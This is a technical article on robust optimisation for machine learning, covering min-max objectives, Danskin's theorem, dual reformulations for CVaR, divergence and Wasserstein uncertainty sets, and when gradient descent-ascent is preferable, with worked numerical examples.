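# Gradient descent-ascent for robust optimisation: convergence, and the choice between it and dual solutions

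## The robust min-max problem and two ways to solve it

Robust optimisation is the part of mathematical optimisation that deals with decisions whose consequences depend on uncertain data. Instead of assuming one value for the uncertain quantities, or one probability distribution over them, the modeller writes down a set of possibilities and picks the decision whose worst outcome within that set is least bad. In machine learning the decision is the vector of model parameters, x. The uncertain quantity y ranges over an uncertainty set Y, and f(x,y) is the loss that results. The problem is

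min over x of max over y in Y of f(x,y).

The inner problem is the maximisation over y with x held fixed. Its value is the worst-case loss, Φ(x) = max over y in Y of f(x,y), so the robust problem is to minimise Φ, a function of x alone. But each evaluation of Φ requires solving the inner problem.

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit this formulation to Soyster in 1973 and say it was then neglected until others took it up in the late 1990s. Scarf had already studied a related problem in 1958, when he asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. His approach, minimising the expected loss under the worst of a set of probability distributions, is now called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn and colleagues present DRO as a compromise between minimising an ordinary expected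 loss, which requires a distribution that nobody knows exactly, and guarding equally against every value in a set, which can make decisions needlessly cautious.

### What the worst case ranges over

In adversarial training, y is a small change to each input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let an attacker add to every image a perturbation δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, and trained the network to minimise the loss under the most damaging δ they could find. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they set ε to 0.3 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. The inner problem splits into a separate maximisation for each image.

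The uncertainty can also be in how much each data point counts, rather than in the inputs. If the losses are ℓ₁(x), …, ℓₙ(x), the objective is the weighted sum of qᵢℓᵢ(x), and the uncertainty set contains the weight vectors q close to the uniform weights 1/n. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, measure closeness by a divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, and they cap it at a chosen radius. For large samples, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, so minimising it favours models whose losses are both low and fairly even.

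Group DRO reweights whole groups of data instead of single points. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier can score well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so errors on them barely change the average. They divided the data into four groups by bird type and background, and allowed any mixture of the groups. The objective is linear in the group weights, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss.

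A small example will serve for much of what follows. Take three data points whose losses under the current parameters are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, with weights q = (q₁, q₂, q₃) on them. The objective is

f(x,q) = 0.2q₁ + 0.5q₂ + 1.1q₃.

Equal weights give the ordinary average loss, 0.6. If q may be any set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, the worst choice is (0, 0, 1) and the worst-case loss is 1.1. If no weight may exceed one half, the worst choice is (0, ½, ½) and the worst-case loss is 0.8. The uncertainty set therefore determines how far the training objective moves from the average loss towards the largest single loss. As training changes x, the three losses change, and the worst weights may change too.

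### Terms for shape and size

The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a descent step subtracts a multiple of it and an ascent step adds a multiple of it. In the three-point example, the gradient with respect to q is the list of losses, (0.2, 0.5, 1.1).

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and concave if its negative is convex. This makes every local minimum of a convex function global, and every local maximum of a concave function global. Linear functions are both convex and concave. The loss of a neural network is generally nonconvex in its parameters x, while a reweighted loss is linear, and hence concave, in the weights y. Reweighting problems with neural networks are therefore nonconvex-concave.

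A function of y is strongly concave with constant μ > 0 if it stays concave after we add (μ/2)‖y‖² to it. Its downward curvature is then at least μ everywhere, so it cannot have a flat top and its maximiser is unique. A function is ℓ-smooth if a move of length d changes its gradient by at most ℓd, which limits its curvature to at most ℓ. The ratio κ = ℓ/μ is the condition number of the inner problem. For example, −50y₁² − ½y₂² has downward curvature 100 along y₁ and 1 along y₂, so κ = 100, and an ascent step small enough to be stable along y₁ makes slow progress along y₂.

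The probability simplex is the set of weight vectors with no negative entries and a sum of 1; for three weights it is a triangle. Projection onto a set replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside, so an algorithm can use it to keep y within Y after a step. For perturbations between −ε and ε, projection clips each entry to that range. Projection onto the simplex must also restore the sum to 1. For example, the entries of (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) add up to 1.3, and the nearest point of the simplex is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

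### When the order of min and max matters

In the robust problem, y is chosen after x and can depend on it. Reversing the order gives max over y of min over x of f(x,y). The value of this problem can never exceed that of the min-max problem, because x, which minimises f, can now depend on y, while y can no longer depend on x.

Sometimes the advantage is zero. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are equal when x and y both range over simplices and f is linear in each. In 1958 Sion extended the result to functions that are convex in x and concave in y, on convex sets of which at least one is compact, meaning closed and bounded. When both sets are compact there is also a saddle point, which is a pair (x\*, y\*) such that no other x lowers f with y fixed at y\*, and no other y raises f with x fixed at x\*. Namkoong and Duchi work in this setting, with convex losses and a compact set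 of parameters, and their algorithm searches for the saddle point directly.

Outside the convex-concave case, the min-max and max-min values can differ. For example, let f(x,y) = (x − y)², which is not concave in y, with x and y both between 0 and 1. If x is chosen after y, setting x = y gives f = 0, so the max-min value is 0. If y is chosen after x, x = ½ minimises the worst case, and the min-max value is ¼.

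For neural networks, the more relevant failure is that of convexity in x. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example f(x,y) = −x² + 5xy − y², which is concave in y and nonconvex in x. The best response to a fixed x is y = 5x/2, which gives Φ(x) = 21x²/4. The robust choice is therefore x = 0, which minimises Φ, and the response is y = 0. But (0,0) is not a saddle point, because when y is held at 0, f becomes −x², and any change in x lowers it. Such a change would be a mistake for a robust learner, since y would respond and the loss would rise.

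So robust learning requires an x with a low Φ(x), but not a saddle point, which may not exist. Jin and colleagues point out that sin(x + y) has no saddle point, whereas a minimiser of Φ always exists when f is continuous and both sets are compact. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) likewise holds that most machine-learning applications call for the sequential version of the problem, in which y responds to x. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, observe that practitioners generally want the robust classifier x and have little interest in recovering the adversarial example y.

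For the same reason, finding the worst-case weights once and then training with them fixed is not a reliable way to solve the robust problem. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the losses are convex and the sets are convex and compact, the robust solution is among the minimisers of the weighted loss for some fixed distribution. Finding that distribution, however, means solving the robust problem first. For nonconvex losses, they construct a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss for any fixed weights gives a parameter whose worst-case loss is 1.0.

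### The gradient of the worst-case loss

Minimising Φ by gradient steps requires its gradient, and at first sight that looks awkward. When x moves, the maximiser y\*(x) moves as well, so one might expect to have to differentiate the solution of the inner problem. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, removes the need. Suppose that Y is compact, that f is continuous and differentiable in x, and that its x-gradient varies continuously with x and y. If the inner problem has a unique maximiser y\* at x, then Φ is differentiable there and

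∇Φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*).

We solve the inner problem for y\*, then differentiate f with respect to x while holding y fixed at y\*. The change in y\* as x varies does not contribute to the gradient because, at a maximum, no small feasible change in y increases f to first order. The theorem does not require f to be convex in x.

In the three-point example with unrestricted weights, the maximiser is (0, 0, 1), so the gradient of Φ is the gradient of the third loss. With weights capped at one half, the gradient of Φ is the average of the gradients of the second and third losses.

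This result depends on the maximiser being unique. Suppose training lowers the third loss and raises the second until both equal 0.8. With unrestricted weights, every split between those two points is then a maximiser, and Φ has a kink. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher's (2023) slides for a course at EPFL, illustrates the problem with the function Φ(x) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of xδ, which is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives an x-gradient of 1, which suggests moving x downwards, but |x| rises in both directions from 0. The general form of Danskin's theorem covers such points. It gives the slope of Φ in a direction d as the largest value of ⟨d, ∇ₓf(x, y\*)⟩ over all the maximisers y\*, so one maximiser is not enough to compute it.

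Mądry and colleagues overlooked this in their corollary to the theorem, where they claimed that the negative gradient at any single maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for Φ. They proved that Φ rises along the positive gradient and inferred that it falls along the negative one, but this inference fails at a kink, as |x| shows. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which a step along the negative gradient can raise the robust loss however small the learning rate. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The paper's method, designed to find true descent directions, made faster early progress on some networks with smooth activations. Standard adversarial training still did better on networks with the common combination of ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and current theory cannot explain why.

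Strong concavity in y avoids the problem by making the maximiser unique. Lin and colleagues show that, for a smooth f, the maximiser moves at most κ times as far as x does. With plain concavity, the x-gradient at any maximiser is still a subgradient of Φ (a generalised slope that remains meaningful at kinks), which their convergence analysis can use.

The point y\* must also be a true maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which treats losses that are not differentiable in x, describes a case where a wrongly chosen y gives a zero direction, so descent stops even though Φ could still decrease.

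### Removing the inner problem or tracking it

Danskin's theorem reduces the robust problem to finding y\*, exactly or approximately, at each x the algorithm visits. One way to do this is to solve the inner problem through its dual. For many uncertainty sets, the inner maximum equals either a closed formula or a minimum over a few multipliers, each corresponding to one constraint of the set. In the second case, the robust problem becomes an ordinary minimisation over x and the multipliers together. In the reweighting problem of Namkoong and Duchi, for instance, two scalar variables replace the n weights. The dual also yields the worst-case weights, and by Danskin's theorem the gradient of Φ is then the gradient of the losses averaged with those weights.

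The other way keeps y as a variable and updates it alongside x. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) repeats a descent step on x and an ascent step on y, using ∇ₓf(x,y) at the current y to approximate ∇Φ(x). The approximation is accurate only if y stays close to the maximiser, which moves as x changes, and most of the theory of GDA is about ensuring that it does.

The dual of the inner problem can be used even when f is nonconvex in x. Taking this dual differs from exchanging the min over x with the max over y, which generally fails for nonconvex f, as the examples above show. The dual leaves x fixed, so it needs only concavity in y, a convex set Y and a mild regularity condition on the constraints. In the three-point example, the inner problem depends on the model only through the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, so the worst-case weights would be the same whether those numbers came from a linear regression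 or a very large neural network. Sagawa and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent on the dual among the established methods for nonconvex DRO, alongside direct min-max optimisation. With either method, nonconvexity in x means that gradient steps may settle at a point that is not the global minimum of Φ.

Input perturbations are harder to handle because the loss of a deep network is not concave in δ. The inner problem therefore has no exact dual in general, and a numerical search may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient ascent from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but their loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is evidence that ascent finds strong perturbations, though it cannot rule out a rare and much worse one that gradient steps do not reach.

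## Solving the worst case exactly with duality

The dual of the inner problem replaces a constraint on y with a price. Suppose y must satisfy g(y) ≤ ρ, where g measures how far y departs from its nominal value. Drop that constraint, and instead charge λ ≥ 0 for each unit by which g(y) exceeds ρ and refund λ for each unit by which it falls short. The maximum then becomes

D(λ) = λρ + max over y of [f(x,y) − λg(y)].

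For any y that satisfies the constraint, the constraint term in the Lagrangian is at least zero, so D(λ) is at least as large as f(x,y). Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss Φ(x), which is called weak duality. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. If that bound equals Φ(x), strong duality holds, and minimising D over x and λ together solves the robust problem.

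Weak duality also provides a check on any proposed solution. A permitted y gives the lower bound f(x,y) on Φ(x), and a multiplier λ gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, both y and λ are optimal.

Duality helps only if the maximisation inside D is easier than the original one. It usually is for the uncertainty sets below, because only the constraint linked the data points in the original problem.

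### A linear model with shifted inputs

Let a be the features of one data point and xᵀa the model's prediction. An adversary may add to a any perturbation δ of norm at most ε, which changes the prediction by xᵀδ. Pricing the size of δ gives

D(λ) = λε + max over δ of [xᵀδ − λ‖δ‖].

The dual norm of x, written ‖x‖∗, is the largest value of xᵀδ among perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. If λ is smaller than ‖x‖∗, some δ has xᵀδ > λ‖δ‖, and the adversary can scale it up without limit, so the bound is infinite. If λ is at least ‖x‖∗, the penalty λ‖δ‖ is at least xᵀδ for every δ, so δ = 0 is optimal and the bound is λε. The lowest bound is therefore ε‖x‖∗.

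When every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of x. When the Euclidean length of δ must be at most ε, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of x. Take x = (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.1. Under the first limit, δ = (0.1, −0.1) raises the prediction by 0.07, which is 0.1 × 0.7. Under the second, δ = (0.06, −0.08) raises it by 0.05, which is 0.1 × 0.5. Both perturbations reach the upper bound, so both are optimal.

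The loss determines where the penalty enters the objective. With a target b and absolute error, the worst-case loss is |b − xᵀa| + ε‖x‖∗, which is ordinary regression with a norm penalty. With squared error, the penalty goes inside the square, giving (|b − xᵀa| + ε‖x‖∗)². For logistic regression with labels b = ±1, it goes inside the exponential, giving log(1 + exp(−b·xᵀa + ε‖x‖∗)).

These formulas are exact even though all three losses are convex in δ and the general theory requires concavity. They work because δ affects the loss only through the single number xᵀδ, and each loss is largest at one end of that number's range. In a deep network, δ acts through many hidden units, so this shortcut no longer works.

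### A cap on each weight

Suppose the adversary can reweight N data points with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N, but can give each point a weight of at most 1/(αN), where α is between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss is then the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is roughly the average of the worst fraction α of the losses.

Since the weights sum to 1, any number η satisfies

Σ qᵢℓᵢ = η + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − η).

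A loss below η contributes at most zero to the last sum. A loss above η contributes at most its excess times the cap. Writing (t)₊ for the larger of t and 0, we get

Σ qᵢℓᵢ ≤ η + (1/(αN)) Σ (ℓᵢ − η)₊.

The minimum of the right-hand side over η equals the worst-case loss. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to turn CVaR training into an ordinary average-loss problem with one extra parameter, η. This parameter is the multiplier for the constraint that the weights sum to 1, and it acts as a threshold.

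For the earlier losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 with α = 2/3, the cap on each weight is one half. The worst weights are again (0, ½, ½), which give a value of 0.8. In the dual, the threshold η = 0.5 gives 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. The two values agree, so the CVaR is 0.8. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6 both give 0.85, which is a valid upper bound but not the lowest.

Every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gives 0.8, because two capped weights sum to exactly 1. Kuhn and colleagues show that a quantile of the losses, the value at risk, is always a minimiser, and by their definition it is 0.2 here. The choice of threshold matters slightly in code. At η = 0.5 the second loss is at the kink of (t)₊, and software that takes the slope there to be zero will leave the second data point out of the gradient. At η = 0.3 the slopes give the correct weights, (0, ½, ½). With α = ½ the cap is 2/3, so the worst weights are (0,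 ⅓, ⅔), the CVaR is 0.9, and η = 0.5 is the only minimiser.

### A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence

A cap tends to push weights to zero or to the maximum. A smoother adversary may choose any weights on the simplex but pays for moving away from equal weights. The usual charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ log(Nqᵢ), which is zero when all weights equal 1/N. The inner problem is then

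max over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ log(Nqᵢ),

where the modeller fixes λ in advance. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one point to another must change nothing to first order, so the derivative ℓᵢ − λ log(Nqᵢ) − λ has the same value for every i. Solving for qᵢ gives weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ):

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ).

Substituting them back makes the individual losses cancel and leaves the log-mean-exponential loss,

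λ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)].

With λ = 0.5, the exponentials for the three losses are 1.492, 2.718 and 9.025. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.113, 0.205 and 0.682. The average loss under these weights is 0.875 and their KL divergence is 0.266, so the primal value is 0.875 − 0.5 × 0.266 = 0.742. The formula gives the same value, 0.5 × log(4.412) = 0.742.

Kuhn and colleagues also write this loss as the minimum over a single shift τ of τ + λ[(1/N) Σ exp((ℓᵢ − τ)/λ) − 1]. The minimum is at τ = 0.742, where the expression also equals 0.742. Any other shift gives an upper bound on the loss. For example, shifts of 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.764 and 0.765.

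As λ grows, the value falls towards the average loss, 0.6, and as λ approaches zero, it rises towards the largest loss, 1.1. For large λ, it is close to the average plus the variance divided by 2λ. The variance of the three losses is 0.14, so this approximation gives 0.74 even at λ = 0.5. When λ is small, the exponentials can overflow. Subtracting the largest loss from every loss before exponentiating, then adding it back at the end, avoids this. Exponentiated gradient reaches weights of the same exponential form through repeated small steps.

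### One formula for all divergence balls

KL is one member of a family of divergences. Each member has a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, and measures the distance of q from equal weights by (1/N) Σ φ(Nqᵢ). Suppose the adversary may use any weights whose divergence is at most ρ. We need one multiplier, λ ≥ 0, for the radius and another, η, for the sum of the weights. With both constraints priced, the Lagrangian is

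η + λρ + Σ [qᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) − (λ/N) φ(Nqᵢ)].

Each weight now appears in its own term and can be chosen separately. Put t = Nqᵢ, and define the conjugate of φ as φ\*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of [st − φ(t)]. Maximising term by term gives

Φ(x) = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of η + λρ + (λ/N) Σ φ\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

The t that attains each conjugate, divided by N, is the worst-case weight of that point.

For KL, φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 and φ\*(s) = eˢ − 1. The best η then has a closed form, and substituting it leaves λρ + λ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)] to minimise over λ. Set ρ = 0.266, the divergence found above. At λ = 0.5 the value is 0.133 + 0.742 = 0.875, while λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 give 0.881 and 0.879. So a KL penalty of 0.5 and a KL ball of radius 0.266 produce the same weights for these losses. Their optimal values differ because the penalised objective subtracts the penalty term, 0.133. As training changes the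 losses, fixing either the penalty or the radius lets the other change.

With the χ² divergence, this kind of robustness resembles a penalty on the spread of the losses, because the worst-case loss is exactly the average plus √(2ρ × variance) as long as no weight reaches zero. This formula uses the convention of Levy and colleagues, φ(t) = ½(t − 1)², in which the worst weights are (1/N)(1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/λ)₊. For the three losses with ρ = 0.07, the solution is η = 0.6 and λ = 1, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The primal value is 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.55 = 0.74 and the dual value is 0.6 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.74, which both match the formula's 0.6 + 0.14. The formula holds for these losses up to ρ = 0.4375, where the first weight reaches zero. Kuhn and colleagues define the χ² divergence without the factor ½, so a radius of 0.07 in Levy and colleagues' convention is 0.14 in theirs.

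CVaR fits the same formula. Its φ is zero between 0 and 1/α and infinite elsewhere, its conjugate is (s)₊/α, and λ drops out.

For divergences whose φ grows only linearly, such as total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), the adversary may be able to put weight on outcomes that never occurred in the data. The worst case then depends on the highest loss anywhere in the sample space. KL and χ² rule this out because they are infinite for any distribution that puts weight on such outcomes. If the adversary can only reweight the data, the worst-case loss in a total variation ball of radius ρ is ρ times the largest loss plus (1 − ρ) times the CVaR at level 1 − ρ. With ρ = ⅓, the three losses give ⅓ × 1.1 + ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.9. The adversary achieves this by moving all the weight of the first point to the third.

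### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move the data points, whereas a divergence ball lets it change how much each one counts. Let c(z, ẑ) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from ẑ to z, often the distance between them. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution that the adversary can make from the data at an average cost of at most ρ.

The average cost is the only constraint that links the N data points. Once the adversary pays λ per unit of cost, each observed point ẑᵢ moves to wherever its own loss minus its own transport charge is largest. The worst-case loss is

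Φ(x) = min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + (1/N) Σ max over z of [ℓ(x,z) − λc(z, ẑᵢ)].

In *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues point out that duality can greatly reduce computation. Deciding whether a given distribution lies in the ball is #P-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Yet the dual is a convex problem in the single variable λ, provided we can evaluate the maximum for each point.

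For some losses that maximum has a formula. Suppose the penalty for moving a point is λ times the distance moved, z can be anywhere in space, and the loss is convex in z with steepest slope L. If λ ≥ L, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so each maximum is the observed loss. If λ < L, moving a point far enough in the steepest direction raises the loss above the penalty by any amount, so the maximum is infinite. The best multiplier is therefore λ = L, and the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ρL. Kuhn and colleagues show that usually no distribution attains this value. The adversary approaches it by moving an ever smaller fraction of the probability ever further away, so there may be no worst-case dataset to inspect.

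For a linear model with absolute error, when only the features can move, L is the dual norm ‖x‖∗, so the penalty is the same as with a separate limit on each point. With errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, x = (0.3, −0.4) and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, both sets give a worst-case mean error of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. The two sets give different results for logistic loss. The Wasserstein penalty ρ‖x‖∗ is added outside the loss and is at least as severe, because the adversary can use the whole budget on a few points. With squared error and a nonzero x, the worst case is infinite if the Wasserstein set limits the average distance moved, because the gain from a long move grows faster than the distance.

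Outside such cases, the maximum over z is the hard part. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists four settings where it is tractable: a finite set of possible outcomes, losses that are piecewise concave in the data, generalised linear models on the whole space, and smooth losses with a strongly convex transport cost and a small enough radius. In the last setting, λ is large enough for the transport penalty to outweigh the upward curvature of the loss, so each data point has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find.

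They propose adding an entropy term to the transport cost, which smooths the Wasserstein dual by replacing the hard maximum for each point with a log-mean-exponential over possible locations. The smoothed dual is exact for the uncertainty set defined by the new cost, but not for the original Wasserstein ball.

A correct dual may not make the computation easier. Kuhn and colleagues show that in the limiting case where each point can move by at most ρ, and points cannot share their budgets, the worst-case expectation is the average over the points of the largest loss within distance ρ of each. This is the objective of adversarial training, and its inner maximisation still has to be solved.

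### Conditions for exactness

Weak duality holds without convexity or concavity assumptions, but strong duality needs an objective that is concave in y, a convex uncertainty set and a regularity condition. The most common regularity condition is Slater's, which requires a feasible point that satisfies every nonlinear constraint strictly.

Without concavity, the dual can be too pessimistic. Suppose the adversary maximises f(y) = y² over 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, subject to y ≤ 1. The true maximum is 1. Adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and maximising over y between 0 and 2 gives λ + max(0, 4 − 2λ), which has a minimum of 2 at λ = 2. This is the worst case for an adversary that can choose y at random and only has to keep its average at most 1. It would pick 0 or 2 with equal probability, which gives f an average of 2.

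The Wasserstein dual can be exact even when the loss is not concave in the data, because the adversary chooses a whole distribution and the expected loss is linear in that distribution. Kuhn and colleagues prove strong duality when the radius is positive, the expected loss under the data distribution is above minus infinity, and the loss is upper semicontinuous in z, meaning that it never jumps above its value at a point as z approaches that point. The nonconcavity remains in the dual's maximisation over z.

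For divergence balls they require a positive radius and a φ that is continuous at 1. Equal weights then lie strictly inside the ball, so Slater's condition holds. At radius zero the ball contains only the equal weights. The KL formula's bound for the three losses then falls towards the correct value of 0.6 as λ grows, but no finite λ attains it. A very small radius can cause similar numerical problems because the best λ becomes very large.

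### Three meanings of "closed form"

Papers on robust optimisation often describe a worst case as having a closed form or a tractable reformulation, but the work needed to solve it can vary considerably. Sometimes there is an explicit maximiser, and a few lines of arithmetic give y\*. Other cases require a search over one or two scalars, or a dedicated solver if the reformulation is a finite convex programme with many variables and constraints.

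| Uncertainty set | Work left at fixed x |
|---|---|
| Norm-bounded shift, linear model | Explicit: evaluate a dual norm |
| Any weights on the simplex | Explicit: take the largest loss |
| KL penalty | Explicit: exponentiate and normalise |
| Capped weights (CVaR) | One threshold, which sorting finds |
| KL ball | Search over λ |
| General φ-divergence ball | Search over λ and η |
| Wasserstein ball, convex loss with bounded slope on the whole space | Explicit: compute the steepest slope |
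| Wasserstein ball, piecewise concave loss on a convex set | Finite convex programme |

The searches are fast. For CVaR and the χ² problems, Levy and colleagues solve the inner problem for n losses in time proportional to n log n, about as long as sorting them takes. Computing the losses will usually take far longer.

A finite convex programme takes more computation to solve. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, treat uncertainty sets defined by bounds on means and second moments. When the loss is the largest of several quadratic functions and the data lie in an ellipsoid, the dual is a semidefinite programme, in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Each quadratic function adds another matrix. For the Wasserstein case in the last row, Shafiee and colleagues note that including the model parameters as variables keeps the problem convex only if the loss is convex in them.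 With a neural network, the finite reformulation may still exist, but a convex solver can no longer minimise it over x.

Some sets also have no compact dual. In *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Tian and Zeng (2026) describe duality as the dominant approach to standard DRO models, but report cases where the compact reformulations they examined were unavailable or hard to compute. They instead work with the distributions directly, adding worst-case distributions to the problem as cuts.

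### Training with the dual

When what remains can be solved by an explicit formula or a short search, we can train the model in two ways. The first treats the multipliers as extra parameters and minimises over them and x together. For CVaR, a step on x uses the gradients of the losses above the threshold η, each scaled by 1/(αN). The slope in η is 1 − k/(αN), where k is the number of losses above η. In the three-point example, one loss is above η = 0.6, so the slope is 1 − ½ = ½ and descent lowers η towards its optimal range. If each ℓᵢ is convex in x, the joint problem is also convex.

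The other method solves the inner problem again at every step. It computes all N losses, finds the worst-case weights, and updates x with the weighted average of the gradients, as Danskin's theorem allows. Both methods are simplest with the full dataset, because small-batch gradients can be biased or unstable for some of these duals.

The dual problem either minimises one objective over x and the multipliers together or eliminates the multipliers. In both cases, no ascent variable has to track x as it changes, so there is no ratio of ascent to descent step sizes to tune. The learning rate for x still needs choosing.

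The dual also gives the exact value of Φ(x), the quantity that training is meant to reduce, so it can be used to compare two checkpoints. The current objective in gradient descent-ascent can understate this value. In the capped three-point example, if y has not moved from equal weights, the objective is 0.6 although the worst case is 0.8. An imperfect multiplier overstates the worst case instead. A threshold of 0.6 gives 0.85, which still guarantees that no permitted weights can produce a higher loss.

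## When to use descent-ascent instead of a dual solution

If a dual works in training, there is little reason to run an ascent as well. Whether it works depends on whether the inner problem has a dual that a computer can evaluate, whether small random batches of data give unbiased estimates of the dual's gradient, and whether those estimates keep a reasonable size as the multipliers change. It also depends on whether the problem is small and structured enough for an optimisation solver, which uses all the data at once and so avoids the difficulties with batches. Descent-ascent becomes attractive when one of these conditions fails, but it is not the only alternative.

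### Inner problems without a usable dual

The standard case for descent-ascent is training a deep network against input perturbations. The loss is not concave in the perturbation y, so the dual gives at best an upper bound on the worst-case loss Φ(x), and computing that bound requires a global maximisation as hard as the original problem. Adversarial training therefore keeps y as a variable and updates it by gradient ascent, although this underestimates Φ(x) if the ascent stops at a local maximum that is not global.

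The uncertainty set can also cause the difficulty, even when the loss is linear in the uncertain data. Tian and Zeng describe two such cases. The first is a set that bounds a second moment from below as well as from above. The multiplier for the lower bound adds a convex quadratic term to the maximisation over the data, which is then no longer concave. The second is a set with local information, such as a requirement that a given share of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The dual then contains indicator functions, which jump at the edge of each region, and the number of possible combinations of regions that a data point can belong to grows exponentially with the number of regions. Gradient ascent also handles this second kind of set poorly, because the gradient of an indicator function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

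For a Wasserstein ball and a smooth loss, it can be enough to dualise only the transport budget that the data points share. We fix the multiplier λ on that budget high enough that each point's penalised loss has a single maximum, then run gradient ascent on each point separately.

### Whether a mini-batch gives the right gradient

Stochastic gradient descent relies on mini-batch gradients that are correct on average. The CVaR dual, η + (1/(αN)) Σ (ℓᵢ − η)₊, provides them because it applies the nonlinear function to each loss separately and then averages, so a random data point gives an unbiased estimate. In group DRO, the worst-case loss is the largest of several group means. A mini-batch gives only noisy estimates of those means, and taking the largest of them generally gives a biased estimate of the worst-case loss.

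Suppose two groups each have losses of 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both means are 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 0.5. If we draw one example from each group and take the larger loss, its expected value is 0.75, because it is 0 only when both draws are 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Larger batches reduce the error slowly. The expected maximum of the two groups' average losses is 0.69 with two examples per group, 0.59 with ten, and 0.53 with a hundred.

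The gradient is biased as well as the value, so the error affects training. Suppose every example in group A has a loss of 0.4, while examples in group B have a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Group B has the higher mean loss, 0.5, so the gradient of Φ is the gradient of group B's mean loss. With one draw from each group, however, A has the larger loss whenever the draw from B has a loss of 0. On average, half of the steps therefore train on A, and the other half train only on B's high-loss examples.

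The min-max objective avoids this. For two groups, it is q_A times the mean loss of A plus q_B times the mean loss of B. This is linear in the losses, so if we fix q before drawing the examples, we can replace each mean with a sampled loss without changing the expected value. For example, if each group's loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the estimate averages 0.5 for every q. The objective is also linear in q, so its gradient in q is the list of group means, which the sampled losses estimate without bias.

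The ascent steps still have to find the maximum, but they do so over many batches. Suppose they use exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the step size times that group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the loss is always 0.4 in group A and either 0 or 1 in group B, each step changes the logarithm of q_B/q_A by the step size times group B's sampled loss minus group A's. This difference has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If x stays fixed, the mean of the accumulated change is twice its standard deviation after 100 steps and ten times after 2,500. Descent-ascent in effect averages the group losses over time, but its weights lag behind changes in x.

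Sagawa and colleagues rejected stochastic gradient descent on the group DRO dual for this reason. The noise can be severe in their waterbird data, where a random batch of 128 images would contain only one or two of the 56 waterbirds on land. Their descent-ascent algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the same number of passes through the data, because computing losses and gradients takes most of the time. In their pseudocode, the descent step uses weights just updated using the same example. This reintroduces a slight dependence between weights and losses, which shrinks as the ascent step size does. Sagawa and colleagues proved convergence only for convex losses.

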